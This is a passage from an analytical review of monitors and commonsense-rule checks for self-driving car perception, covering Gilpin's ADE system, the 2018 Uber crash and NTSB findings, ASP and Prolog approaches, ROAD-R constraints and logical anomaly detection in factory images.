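The main test case was a skid on a motorway off-ramp, in which the driver brakes during a fast turn and only the rear tyres lose their grip. Gilpin ran the simulation four times. The generated account starts from the force on the rear wheels, which had exceeded the traction limit. The next steps are the inferences that friction had fallen and that the force pressing the tyres onto the road must therefore have fallen too. The account also includes a statement that this is consistent with the accelerometers, and it ends with a summary for each tyre. The table compares this summary with the one for a safe left turn.

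| Force pressing on the tyre | Left front | Right front | Left rear | Right rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skid | decreased | increased | decreased | decreased |
| Safe left turn | decreased | increased | decreased | increased |

The only difference is in the right rear tyre. In a left turn, the car's weight shifts to the right, so the force on both right-hand tyres should rise. In the skid, it rose only on the front right tyre.

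The account is less certain than it sounds, because friction depends on the road as well as on the force pressing the tyre down. A patch of ice would reduce friction without changing that force. The conclusion that the force "must have" decreased therefore holds only if the road surface stays the same, a premise missing from the printed account. *Causal Reasoning and Rationalization in Electronics* calls this kind of causal argument a rationalization, because it explains the observed behaviour without guaranteeing it, and other arguments may fit the same circuit.

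The thesis's examples of braking, skidding and turning all explain why a quantity has its value. None of them uses a contradiction to find a broken part, as the circuit example does. The closest is an illustration in Gilpin's 2018 talk, in which the program flags a tyre pressure sensor as anomalous given the snow, the chains and the state of the engine, and advises the driver to check the right rear wheel. Such a contradiction might arise from readings like those in a log excerpt from the same talk, where the front wheels turn at 81.83 km/h and the rear wheels at 24.24 km/h, since a car cannot travel at both speeds at once.

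### The cost of a model

Gilpin acknowledges several limits. All the logs came from a simulation, which cannot represent every way a real car might fail. She gives sample explanations but does not report how many were right. The mechanical and physics models are separate, so the program cannot determine whether a car is slowing because of its brakes, a hill or both. The program explains events after they happen, and its models would need to run faster to be useful in a moving car.

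Building the model takes the most work. For a new machine, someone has to define the data format, write the rules that pick out intervals, and describe every part as a propagator and every connection as a cell. Mistakes are easy to make. In the thesis's text, a brake reading of 0 means the brakes are off, but its code treats 0 as braking. If the text is right, the program would find braking wherever there was none and draw false conclusions.

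For some components, nobody can write such a model. Gilpin's example is AlphaGo, the neural network system that beat the world's best Go players, and the same is true of the vision network in a self-driving car. A propagator network could still include the vision network as a single premise. If the vision network estimated that a pedestrian was 10 metres away and a radar measured the same pedestrian at 30 metres, the contradiction would make the vision network a possible source of the error.

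Constraint propagation works for distances because equations relate them to other measurements. No such equation exists for a label like "mailbox", so Gilpin turned to commonsense rules for opaque components.

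## What happens when the parts of a system disagree?

Each part of a self-driving car can have its own monitor, but each monitor checks only its own part, while the car has to make a single decision. If the vision network keeps changing its label for something ahead and the laser scanner reports a large object in the same place, another program has to choose which output should affect the steering and brakes.

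Systems usually settle such conflicts with confidence scores, which Gilpin criticises because nobody can interpret them. She notes that many car manufacturers ignore objects with low scores, since a car that reacts to all of them keeps stopping and starting. Her alternative, Anomaly Detection through Explanations (ADE), compares the reasons behind the parts' outputs.

### One language for every part

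Gilpin modelled ADE on human committees. The members of a good committee can see and correct one another's work. This is less efficient than giving each person a separate job, but one bad member does less damage. A supervisor sets the committee's goals. In ADE, the supervisor is a program called the explanation synthesizer. Members of a human committee can also complain to a higher committee about a bad supervisor. The version of ADE that Gilpin tested has only one synthesizer, so if its priorities are wrong, a person has to change them.

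Her simplified car has three parts. Vision labels the objects in camera images. LiDAR, a laser scanner, measures distances by timing reflected light. Tactics covers the brakes, steering and power. Their raw outputs have almost nothing in common, since vision produces words, LiDAR a cloud of points, and tactics a log of numbers. ADE therefore works in three steps.

1. Translate each output into a qualitative description. The vision labels need no translation. One program turns the LiDAR points into objects with sizes and movements, and another summarizes the driving log.
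2. Run a reasonableness monitor on each description, with separate rules for each part.
3. Compare the monitors' reasons. If they are consistent, the synthesizer prints a summary. If they conflict, it decides which part to trust and which to discount.

The monitors output reasons as triples, such as "object 4, has size, large". Every part uses the same format, so the synthesizer can use a conclusion about LiDAR data as a premise in a rule about passengers. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a later conference paper on ADE, describes these explanations as a "debugging language" for the machine itself.

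When a part's output is unreasonable, the synthesizer still keeps some of its information. If the vision system labels the same object as a vehicle and then as a bicycle, the labels are suspect, but they are still useful evidence that something is there. The method needs parts whose information overlaps. If the camera covered only the road ahead and the LiDAR only the road behind, the synthesizer would have nothing to reconcile.

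### A ranked list of priorities

To settle conflicts, the synthesizer uses four priorities in a fixed order:

1. the passengers' safety
2. how safe the passengers feel
3. the passengers' comfort
4. efficiency, such as a short route

Gilpin used only the first in her tests. Her rule is that a passenger is safe if the car keeps the same speed and direction and avoids threatening objects. An object is a threat if it is large, moving and near the car. Backward chaining from the goal "passenger is safe" yields a tree of everything the program has to check:

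```
passenger is safe between moment s and the next moment, t
  AND
    the car moves at velocity V at s
    the car moves at velocity V at t
    for every object:
      AND
        at s:  not moving  OR  not near  OR  not large
        at t:  not moving  OR  not near  OR  not large
```

Every line under an AND must hold, but only one of the alternatives joined by OR needs to. So an object passes as harmless if it lacks any one of the three properties. A plastic bag blowing across the road, for example, passes because it is not large.

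The tree also does not count a truck that has broken down in the car's lane as a threat, because the truck is not moving. Elsewhere in the same chapter, Gilpin writes that a car should stop for any large object in the road that it cannot identify, and that nails and potholes can cause accidents, so her formal definition of a threat is narrower than her account of the dangers. The definition is also too broad in one respect, because it includes a car driving alongside in the next lane. That car is large, moving and near, and the tree does not check whether its path will cross the passenger's.

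The condition about speed and direction is meant to rule out sudden changes. It allows small ones because V is a qualitative description such as "fast".

The list includes nobody outside the car. The system considers a pedestrian only as a possible threat to the car, under the same definition as a runaway truck. Often this makes no difference, because avoiding a collision protects both the passengers and the pedestrian. But a person lying in the road doesn't count as a threat because they aren't moving, and a small child may not count because they aren't large enough. Gilpin's short paper on ADE mentions threats to "passenger (or pedestrian) safety", but its ranked list also covers only passengers. She kept the priorities vague to avoid ethical questions about particular obstacles, but by leaving pedestrians out she still took a position on one of those questions. The crash she used as her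 main example killed a person outside the car and left the person inside unhurt.

### The Uber crash in a simulator

That crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car struck Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the street (Fortune, 2018). In its *Preliminary Report*, published that May, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) wrote that the car's radar and LiDAR first registered her about six seconds before impact, and that the software classified her as an unknown object, then as a vehicle, and then as a bicycle.

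Gilpin and her colleagues recreated the crash in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, then ran ADE on the logs. They repeated the simulation three times to check that the results were consistent. The monitors returned the following.

| Part | Description | Verdict and reason | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | vehicle, bicycle, unknown object | unreasonable: these have nothing in common except that they can be in the same place | discount |
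| LiDAR | large moving object | reasonable: a moving object of this size should be avoided | avoid |
| Tactics | moving fast and straight ahead for 10 seconds | reasonable: the car's motion is consistent | proceed |

The most important conflict is between "avoid" and "proceed". Vision and LiDAR both detect something, and their descriptions differ only in clarity.

The synthesizer evaluates the tree. The car's speed and direction are constant, so the first two lines hold. The LiDAR object is moving, near and large, so none of the three alternatives holds. The program adds a new fact, "object 4 is a threat", which violates the top priority. It therefore relies on the LiDAR data, discounts the vision data, and outputs a recommendation to veer and slow down, with a note that the car is going too fast to stop suddenly.

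The program gives the LiDAR report priority because it concerns the passengers' safety, not because the program has calculated that the report is probably true. It would also give priority to a faulty scanner that reported a large moving object on an empty road. The advice to veer and slow down also breaks the half of the safety rule about keeping the same speed and direction, and the tree cannot weigh a sudden manoeuvre against a threat. Gilpin acknowledges the related difficulty that several reasonable actions may each have a convincing explanation. She suggests simulating the consequences of each action and choosing the least bad, but left this for future work.

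Gilpin supplied some of the key inputs by hand. She used no vision network and entered the changing labels herself, following the accident report. CARLA could not simulate a pedestrian with a bicycle, so she added noise to the LiDAR data and extended the detected object to the length of a bicycle. That adjustment affects one of the three conditions for a threat, that the object is large. She also chose the three parts of the car as the minimum needed to explain this crash and to run her other test. The simulation is therefore a worked example of ADE reaching a sensible answer from suitable facts, and only weak evidence about accidents for which nobody has prepared the facts.

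### What the investigators found

Gilpin's thesis gives failed communication between subsystems as the root cause of the crash. The NTSB's preliminary report assigned no cause, but its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gave a different one nine months before she submitted the thesis. The probable cause was that the operator failed to monitor the road and the car because she was looking at her phone. The NTSB also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, overseeing its operators poorly, and lacking measures against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Other factors were that the pedestrian, who was impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk, and that Arizona did too little to oversee such tests.

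The two reports also differ on what the car did.

| | Preliminary report, 2018 | Final report, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | unknown object, vehicle, bicycle | vehicle, then several switches between "other" and vehicle, then bicycle, "other" and bicycle again |
| Source of the labels | the self-driving software | radar for the first, LiDAR for the rest |
| Emergency braking | not enabled under computer control | held back for one second, then allowed only if it could prevent the crash |
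| Warning to the operator | none, by design | a sound 0.2 seconds before impact |
| The operator's account or actions | told investigators she was watching the car's display | was streaming a television show on her phone |

In Gilpin's simulation, the camera's labels were unstable and LiDAR was reliable, but in the real car the unstable labels came from LiDAR. Each time an object's label changed, the car's software discarded the object's tracking history, so it could not determine where the object was heading and often predicted that it would stay still. If ADE had received this output, it would have flagged LiDAR's labels as inconsistent, and an object that the software treated as static might have failed the "moving" condition for a threat. Gilpin's LiDAR program uses the raw points, not labels, so it might have tracked the pedestrian's movement correctly. In that case, much of the benefit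 would have come from having a second, independent way to track her.

A monitor would also have had little time to act. The label "bicycle" first appeared 2.6 seconds before impact. Until then the software had switched only between "vehicle" and "other", which do not contradict each other, because "other" means that the software could not identify the object. By the NTSB's estimate, an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully about two seconds before impact. A monitor that flagged only contradictory labels would therefore have had roughly half a second to act before braking had to begin. One that flagged any unstable label would have had about two seconds, since the label had changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. However, it would also flag many harmless changes.

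ADE's advice to slow down was sound. When the radar first detected the pedestrian, she was about 107 metres ahead and the car was travelling at 44 mph. A steady deceleration of 1.8 metres per second squared, about a quarter of what Uber's software permitted, would have stopped the car before it reached her. Veering would have been riskier, and ADE's advice did not include a direction. The pedestrian was crossing from left to right, and 1.5 seconds before impact the software planned to pass her on the right, but within 0.3 seconds she was in that path too.

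The crash did involve one conflict between parts that a ranked list could have settled. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted its own automatic emergency braking, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake module had no way to rank their commands if both systems braked at once. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements, assuming its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

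After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequencies and worked with Volvo on rules for which system has priority when. This supports Gilpin's view that engineers should decide in advance how a machine settles conflicts between its parts, although the solution needed no commonsense knowledge. Uber also stopped discarding tracking histories when labels changed, and made its software allow for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

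Uber had introduced the one-second delay in braking because it worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. A monitor that controlled the brakes would pose the same risk, so its false positives matter as well as the errors it catches.

### Corrupting half the objects

To measure both, Gilpin ran ADE on nuScenes, a public collection of driving data from Boston and Singapore in which each object has a label, a position and a size. She wanted to test ADE on mistakes made by real vision systems, but most of the best-performing systems were not open source. People had also already checked and corrected the published labels, so she inserted errors herself.

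In each frame, her program corrupted a random half of the objects. It either replaced an object's label with another, keeping the overall mix of labels the same, or changed the object's size by up to two standard deviations. She chose that limit to avoid obvious errors, such as a car more than 20 metres wide. The test covered 18,538 labelled objects, and she averaged the results over ten runs.

Gilpin compared three settings. In the first, ADE had no synthesizer and reported every error that any monitor found. In the second, it always preferred one arbitrarily chosen part, and in the third it used the passenger-safety priority. The first three columns of figures below are Gilpin's, and the last two are calculated from them.

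| Setting | Correct judgements | False positives | False negatives | Correct objects that raised an alarm | Corrupted objects caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No synthesizer | 85.6% | 7.1% | 7.3% | 14.2% | 85.4% |
| One part always preferred | 88.9% | 7.9% | 3.2% | 15.8% | 93.6% |
| Safety priority | 93.5% | 4.8% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 96.6% |

Gilpin's three figures add up to 100% in each row, so they are shares of all objects. About half of the objects were correct, so the false positives, which were 4.8% of all objects, were about 9.6% of the correct ones.

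Always preferring one part caught more errors than having no synthesizer, but raised slightly more false alarms. The safety priority did better on both measures. With so many objects, chance should move these percentages by only a fraction of a point, so the ranking seems to help. How much it helps is less certain, because preferring a different part might have scored higher or lower.

The high catch rate is a little surprising because some of the random changes in size must have been tiny, and Gilpin acknowledges that size errors in this range are hard to distinguish from ordinary variation. She expects errors well above two standard deviations to be almost perfectly detectable. Her table combines label and size errors, so the monitor may have done much better on one kind than the other.

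She corrupted single frames rather than sequences because errors lasting several frames would have required her to track each object over time. The test therefore leaves out the kind of error that prompted it, in which an object's label keeps changing as the car approaches.

A correct alarm can also lead to a bad response. In one of Gilpin's examples, the program relabeled a pedestrian, who was fairly close to the car and on its right, as a "traffic cone". The monitor correctly flagged the label because the object was too tall for a cone, but its output ended with "Ignoring objects detected to the right". This counts as a success in the table, but a car that followed the output would ignore the side of the road where the pedestrian was. Ignoring those objects also goes against Gilpin's own principle that the car should keep using the fact that something is there even when the label is wrong.

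### When errors are rare

A car that mislabeled half of all objects would be too unreliable to drive itself, so the table below shows what would happen at lower error rates. It assumes that ADE with the safety priority would still raise an alarm on 96.6% of wrong objects and 9.6% of correct ones.

| Share of objects that are wrong | True alarms per 10,000 objects | False alarms per 10,000 objects | Share of alarms that are right |
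|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,830 | 480 | 91% |
| 10% | 966 | 864 | 53% |
| 1% | 97 | 950 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 959 | 1% |

If 1% of the objects were wrong, ADE would catch nearly all of them, but more than 90% of its alarms would be false. Without the synthesizer, about 94% would be false, so the priority list helps, but most alarms are still false. ADE's overall score would be about 90%, while a monitor that never raised an alarm would score 99% despite catching no errors. This is a reason to distrust overall scores when errors are rare.

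These figures assume that both rates carry over, which may be wrong. Gilpin's sample outputs include an uncorrupted frame in which the monitor judged all 69 objects reasonable. If each correct object had an independent 9.6% chance of raising an alarm, only about one such frame in a thousand would pass without any. Perhaps many of the false alarms in the test came from corrupted objects that led the monitor to flag correct ones nearby, as the instruction to ignore everything on the right would do. If so, false alarms would become rarer as errors did, and ADE would do better than the table implies.

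The catch rate could change too, probably for the worse. A random swap can label a pedestrian as a traffic cone, an error that is easy to detect from the object's height. A real vision network is more likely to confuse things that look alike, such as a pedestrian and a cyclist, whose sizes differ much less.

Gilpin could have checked the effect on false alarms by corrupting 1% of the objects instead of 50%. With 1% corrupted, at least half of ADE's alarms would be right only if it flagged no more than about 1% of the correct objects, roughly a tenth of the rate in her test.

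## Can commonsense rules correct what a self-driving car sees?

ADE could flag a pedestrian that the vision system had labelled as a traffic cone, but it could not supply the right label. Correcting an error is harder than detecting one because the program has to work out what is really there. Several research groups have tried to do this with commonsense rules that add objects the cameras missed or change labels that cannot be right.

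### A rule and its exception

Much of this work uses answer set programming (ASP). A programmer writes facts, rules and constraints, and a general-purpose solver looks for an answer set, which is a set of conclusions that satisfies all of them and in which each conclusion is supported by a fact or rule. A program can have several answer sets, which is useful when a scene has several possible explanations, or none if the constraints cannot all hold.

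ASP suits common sense because it handles default rules well. *AUTO-DISCERN* (Kothawade, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2021) includes a default rule for changing lanes, which in plain English is:

```
Change to the left lane
    if      something other than a vehicle is ahead in the car's lane
            and the car cannot drive over it
            and the car can swerve around it
    unless  the left lane is not clear
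```

The solver handles "unless" through negation as failure, treating a statement as false when it cannot derive it. If no fact places an object in the left lane, the solver concludes that the car may move over. If the next frame shows a cyclist there, the solver withdraws that conclusion. In classical logic, a new fact can add conclusions but never remove one.

Negation as failure is risky when the facts come from a camera. In one of AUTO-DISCERN's printed explanations, the left lane counts as clear because "there is no evidence" of a bicycle, car or pedestrian in it. If the detector misses a car, there is no evidence of that car either, and the rule permits the lane change.

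AUTO-DISCERN leaves the whole driving decision to rules. Neural networks are supposed to describe the scene, and 35 rules then determine whether the car brakes, accelerates, turns or changes lanes. Kothawade and colleagues argue that the decisions will always be correct if the rules and inputs are correct, but the inputs are often wrong. They suggest some safeguards, such as using the lower of the limit read from the sign and a reasonable speed for the surroundings, in case a piece of tape makes a 35 look like an 85. In a timing test on frames from real streets, the slowest decision took 0.87 seconds. People had labelled those frames, so the test did not include errors from a vision system.

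In a recent design, rules still determine the decision, but people no longer write them all. In Wei and AbdAlmageed's *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework Combining Inductive and Deductive Reasoning for Autonomous Driving Planning* (2026), a language model writes three to six ASP rules for each frame. A solver resolves conflicts between the rules, giving priority to emergencies, and its decision guides a neural network that plans the car's path. On nuScenes, the collision rate of planned paths fell from about 0.09% with an earlier planner to 0.07%, and on a subset of turns it fell from about 0.32% to 0.07%. The new planner also includes a physical model of how a car moves, so these figures do not measure how much the rules contributed.

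### The car behind the bus

AUTO-DISCERN infers an action from a scene. *Commonsense Visual Sensemaking for Autonomous Driving* (Suchan, Bhatt and Varadarajan, 2020) instead uses ASP for abduction, inferring the events that would explain the camera data.

The task is to keep track of objects in video. A detector finds the objects in each frame separately, and a tracking program joins these detections into tracks, one for each object. When a car passes behind a bus, the detector can no longer find it. A simple tracker may end the car's track and start a new one when it comes out, as though a different car had appeared from nowhere.

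The program of Suchan and his co-authors processes each frame in five steps.

1. Predict where each tracked object should now be and how large it should look.
2. Measure how much each prediction overlaps with each new detection.
3. Choose one action for every track, such as matching it to a detection, pausing it or ending it.
4. Find an event that explains each pause. The object may have gone behind another one, or the detector may have missed it. An object can hide behind another only if their predicted positions overlap and both were visible until then.
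5. Of all the combinations that satisfy the constraints, pick the one with the most overlap and the fewest unlikely events, such as tracks that start or end.

In one example, the program is tracking a car and a bus. At frame 235, a detection matches the predicted position of the bus almost exactly, but nothing matches the car, and about half of the car's predicted outline lies inside the bus's. The solver pauses the car's track and concludes that the car is behind the bus. At frame 268, a car emerges, and the solver resumes the old track.

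The same reasoning can warn about road users hidden from the cameras. In another scene, a turning car hides a second car at frame 179. The program uses the hidden car's earlier motion to predict that it will reappear at frame 202 and to calculate where. Another rule issues a warning if that place is in front of the self-driving car, so that the self-driving car can slow down in advance.

Abduction finds the best explanation on its list, which may not be the true one. If the detector missed a car next to a bus, "hidden behind the bus" would fit the facts just as well. The program also matches a detection to a track only if both have the same type, so it might have had trouble with the changing labels in the Uber crash, because a "bicycle" could not continue the track of a "vehicle".

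Suchan and colleagues tested the program on KITTI, a public collection of driving videos. For cars, the standard tracking score rose from 45.7% to 50.5%. The score combines three kinds of error, which changed by very different amounts.

| Errors in tracking cars on KITTI | Without abduction | With abduction |
|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 11,182 | 10,439 |
| False detections | 785 | 1,311 |
| One object mistaken for another | 1,097 | 165 |

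Abduction was designed to correct mistaken identities, and it removed 85% of them. It had little effect on missed objects, which made up most of the errors before and after. False detections rose by two thirds, perhaps because the program sometimes kept tracking an object that had gone. On crowded scenes from another collection, the score rose by only 1.2 points.

The solver's speed is a problem in heavy traffic. It processed 32 frames per second with 10 overlapping tracks but only 2 per second with 50, and it took four seconds per frame with 100.

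### Reading the other drivers

The program can reason about a hidden car only if the detector saw the car before it disappeared. In *Correcting Autonomous Driving Object Detection Misclassifications with Automated Commonsense Reasoning*, Kimbrell, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the behaviour of other drivers to try to correct errors about things the detector never saw properly. Similarly, a human driver dazzled by the sun can still tell that a light is red from the traffic crossing in front.

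Their system has five steps.

1. A neural network turns the images from six cameras into a map seen from above, 100 metres on each side, that shows vehicles, road surface and lane markings.
2. A second network classifies what each nearby vehicle is doing, such as turning left or changing to the right lane.
3. A clustering program looks for vehicles that start the same manoeuvre near the same place within 20 seconds. The paper calls this a collective behaviour.
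4. Rules check whether the collective behaviour fits what the car's own detectors report about traffic lights and obstacles.
5. If it does not, the system uses the answer from the rules and discards the detector's.

The rules are written in Prolog, an older logic programming language that also has negation as failure. Here is one of them, slightly simplified.

```
The light ahead is red
    if   the car is near an intersection
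    and  a group of vehicles is driving straight across it
    and  the car is not part of that group
```

Another rule infers a red light from a stopped vehicle in front. The rule for obstacles is a default with exceptions. If a group of vehicles changes lanes at the same place, something is probably blocking the lane, unless an intersection is nearby, since drivers change lanes there for other reasons.

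These rules can work even when a lorry blocks the camera's view of the light or the obstacle. But they depend on other traffic, so on an empty road at night the car would have only its detectors.

The evidence can also be weak. Kimbrell and colleagues argue that a light must be red when so many vehicles are crossing that they can't all be breaking the law, but their clustering program accepts a group of two. Those two vehicles may have set off up to 20 seconds apart, long enough for a light to change.

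Other drivers' behaviour is often ambiguous as well. In *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning in the Traffic Domain*, Gilpin and Ilievski give the example of a driver flashing their headlights, which may mean that the other car's lights are off or that there is danger ahead. A line of cars changing lanes might be avoiding a dead deer or making way for an ambulance.

### Scores in the simulator

Kimbrell and colleagues tested the system on recordings from the CARLA simulator, with 100 or 200 other vehicles in each town. The table shows how often the system was right about whether the car faced a red light. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the score for giving the same answer on every frame, either "red" or "not red", whichever was right more often.

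| Recording | Detector alone | Detector and rules | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town 1, 200 vehicles | 76.3% | 83.9% | 76% |
| Town 2, 100 vehicles | 24.5% | 66.7% | 78% |
| Town 2, 200 vehicles | 50.7% | 84.2% | 50% |
| Town 3, 100 vehicles | 40.8% | 55.0% | 56% |
| Town 3, 200 vehicles | 25.7% | 81.3% | 81% |
| Town 4, 100 vehicles | 35.2% | 40.6% | 68% |
| Town 4, 200 vehicles | 62.7% | 69.3% | 68% |

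The table omits Town 1 with 100 vehicles because the published accuracy for that recording does not fit the other published figures.

The rules improved every score, by between 5 and 56 percentage points. The largest gain was in Town 3 with 200 vehicles, where the detector alone had detected only 10% of the red lights. Kimbrell's *Commonsense Reasoning-Aided Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2025), which describes some of the earlier experiments, reports that the detector was operating in bad weather not included in its training. In four of the seven recordings, the detector was wrong more often than right, which left much room for improvement.

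Giving the same answer every time would have been about as accurate as the combined system in three recordings and much more accurate in two. This comparison understates the value of the rules a little, because a program that always answers "red" would never let the car move. In Town 3 with 200 vehicles, the combined system recognised 84% of the red frames and about 70% of the others, so it could tell them apart fairly well. But accuracy alone makes the system look better than it was.

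The gains also depended on how often the rules applied. For Town 1 with 200 vehicles, Kimbrell reported that the rules were right on every frame with a collective behaviour to reason from. But the combined system scored only 83.9%, because it relied on the detector for the other frames.

Kimbrell and colleagues write that their approach "will always show an improvement". That is too strong, because overriding a detector helps only if the rules are right more often than the detector when the two disagree. The researchers put the rules' accuracy at around 95%, and as low as 70%, on the frames where the rules apply. If a better detector were right on 98% of those frames, replacing its answers with the rules' answers would make the car's perception less accurate.

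The results for obstacles look even better but are weaker evidence for the rules. The detector alone detected a stopped vehicle blocking the road in 23% to 93% of frames, and adding the rules raised this to 100% in all four recordings. But every frame contained an obstruction, so false alarms were impossible and a program that always reported an obstacle would also have scored 100%. Every recording also contained the group lane change that triggers the rule. A fairer test would include cars that change lanes together for some other reason.

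### Running the rules only when the detector is unsure

In a second set of experiments, Kimbrell and colleagues ran the rules only on frames where a network's uncertainty exceeded a threshold. This saves computing time and should also keep the rules from changing some of the detector's correct answers. The network estimates both aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the input, such as a blurred image, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from inputs unlike the training data.

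The traffic light experiment used added noise and aleatoric uncertainty. Accuracy rose by 15 to 31 percentage points in four recordings. The detector was better to begin with, at 61% to 79%, and rarely reported a red light that was not there.

The obstacle test put animals on the road. The detector had never seen an animal in training and missed every one. With the rules, the system found 29% of them in one town and 33% in the other, with no false alarms. This test is more realistic than the one with stopped vehicles, because most frames contained no animal and so gave the system a chance to raise false alarms. But the samples were probably very small. The paper does not give counts, and the percentages would fit 2 frames out of 7 and 2 out of 6.

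It is also unclear how much of this success came from the commonsense rules. Frames with an animal in front of the car tended to have high epistemic uncertainty, and the system used that value to identify the animals. A simpler program that slowed the car whenever uncertainty was high might have found just as many, but the published comparison includes only the detector with and without the rules.

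### Requirements that detectors break

Kimbrell and colleagues wrote rules for a few situations. *ROAD-R* (Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues, 2022) is broader, with 243 requirements for an existing set of 22 driving videos from Oxford. Each object in the videos has labels, chosen from a list of 41, for what it is, what it is doing and where it is.

Most of the requirements forbid two labels from applying to the same object. A traffic light cannot be both red and green, and *Exploiting T-norms for Deep Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) also lists a requirement that a traffic light cannot turn left. Other requirements limit which kinds of object can perform an action, so anything crossing the road must be a pedestrian or a cyclist. Giunchiglia and her co-authors kept only requirements that held for every labelled object in the videos. They left out "pedestrians should cross at crossings"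 because pedestrians often don't. The rules therefore cover only common sense that has no exceptions.

The 41 labels allow about 2.2 trillion combinations, but the requirements permit only about 5 million of them. Six detectors trained on the videos broke at least one requirement in more than 90% of their outputs. All six sometimes labeled a traffic light both red and green.

The 90% figure counts missing labels as well as contradictory ones. Every object must have a type, and everything except a traffic light must have a location, so a detector that outputs no labels breaks both requirements. A detector outputs a label only if its confidence exceeds a threshold, so raising the threshold should produce fewer contradictory labels. Yet the share of outputs that broke a requirement rose to 99% at the highest threshold tested. Many of the violations at high thresholds are therefore probably missing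 labels, which are less absurd than contradictory labels such as a traffic light turning left.

### What enforcing the requirements costs

When a detector's output breaks a requirement, a program can change labels until the output meets every requirement. Giunchiglia and colleagues first tried changing as few labels as possible. If a traffic light is labelled both red and green, removing either label takes one change, so the method gives no basis for choosing between them. They then weighted each label by the detector's usual reliability on that label and its confidence in the particular case. Suppose the detector is equally reliable on both colours and gives red a confidence of 0.9 and green 0.55. The program then removes "green", which has the lower weight, and the light stays labelled red.

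They also trained the detectors with a penalty for broken requirements, and tried three formulas for it. The table shows how each method changed the detectors' average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its detections are right. For the penalty, the table uses the formula with the best average ranking on this measure. Before any correction, the six detectors scored between 27.6 and 30.8.

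| Method | Broken requirements | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Change the fewest labels | none | −0.40 to −0.16 |
| Change the least reliable labels | none | 0 to +0.18 |
| Penalty during training | nearly as many as before | −0.32 to +1.38 |
| Penalty, then change the least reliable labels | none | −0.23 to +1.38 |

Enforcing the requirements barely reduces accuracy if the program accounts for the detector's reliability, and it takes about a thousandth of a second per output. The smallest gains may be luck, since the reported results are the best of several settings for each method. Still, for all six detectors, weighting by reliability did better than changing the fewest labels, which suggests that a system such as Kimbrell's should also consider the detector's confidence before overriding it.

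The benefit is also small. The best combination broke no rules and scored 31.8, compared with 30.8 for the same detector without the rules. Most of its remaining errors, such as missing an object or mistaking a car for a van, must therefore be consistent with all 243 rules. Gilpin's caption monitor could not catch these "plausible and false" errors either.

Training with a penalty improved accuracy more but left most violations in place. By contrast, *A General Framework for Property-Driven Machine Learning* (2025) reports that training on stated properties made networks satisfy them much more often but lowered their prediction performance. It also describes network layers that guarantee certain constraints by design, so no later repair is needed. Rules may be more useful where labelled examples are scarce. According to *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction,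 and Planning* (2025), one form of the penalty improved average precision by up to 3.95% when only a fifth of the data was labelled.

### Catching the annotators' mistakes

*ROAD-Waymo* (Khan, Teeti and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger successor, with 251 requirements and 198,000 video frames from American cities. Training with a penalty again had mixed effects. With the better of two formulas, the test score rose from 15.7 to 16.9 for locations and slightly for types of object, but fell from 16.0 to 15.7 for actions. Training also took 2.75 times as long. The paper does not report how often the trained detectors broke the requirements.

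Khan and colleagues had more success using the rules to check the human labels on the videos. ROAD-R had dropped the rule that nothing can move towards the car and away from it at the same time, because some of the human labels broke it. For the new dataset, Khan and colleagues kept this rule and sent every violation back to the annotators, repeating this four times until none remained. This led to corrections in 6,276 object tracks, about 12% of the total.

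These were real errors, unlike the ones that Gilpin inserted into nuScenes. The rules only showed that some labels could not all be right, and the annotators then decided which to change. They had time to watch the video again, but a moving car would have to decide without that time.

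## How are symbolic checks used in other anomaly detection?

Rules about streets need many exceptions because a street can contain almost anything. On a production line, the camera stays in one place and every box should have the same contents, so the rules for a product may fit on a few lines. Video and network traffic also have regularities that are easy to write down. For example, a car in a video does not vanish for a tenth of a second.

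### Two tangerines and one nectarine

Most detectors for factory images learn what each small region of a normal product looks like and flag regions that look different. This works well for scratches and dents. According to *EviRef* (2026), these methods score close to the maximum on several standard benchmarks, but they assume that an anomaly changes how some local region looks. A box that has three tangerines but is missing its nectarine can look normal in every region.

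*Unsupervised Anomaly Detection and Localization for Visual Quality Inspection* (Bergmann, 2022) distinguishes logical anomalies from structural ones, such as scratches and dents. In his toy dataset, every normal image has one black circle on a white background. A yellow circle is a structural anomaly because the colour is new, while two black circles are a logical anomaly because each looks normal and only the number is wrong. Bergmann's detector, which examines local regions, found the yellow circle but missed the extra black one. A network that reconstructs the whole image found both, but also raised many false alarms on a normal image.

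The software company MVTec published the standard benchmark for logical anomalies, MVTec LOCO, which has 3,644 photographs of five products. The test set includes 561 images with logical anomalies and 432 with structural ones. Bergmann gives the rules in a single paragraph. They are short because people decided in advance what belongs in each product. For example, a breakfast box has two tangerines and one nectarine, always on the left. A bag of screws has two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short screw, and each compartment of a box of pushpins has one pushpin.

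### Counting and measuring

Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SGDB*, describe a system that checks such rules in four steps.

1. A neural network finds the objects in the image and labels each one.
2. A separate reader measures their positions and lengths, and the program attaches each measurement to a nearby object with the same label.
3. The program compares the counts with the required numbers and the measurements with the allowed ranges.
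4. It combines the deviations into a score and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold.

People write the required counts, and the program takes the allowed ranges from normal images. In one bag, the screw that should have been the short one was 428 pixels long, above the allowed range of 196 to 363 pixels. If the program cannot measure an object, it still counts the object and reports the measurement as unavailable.

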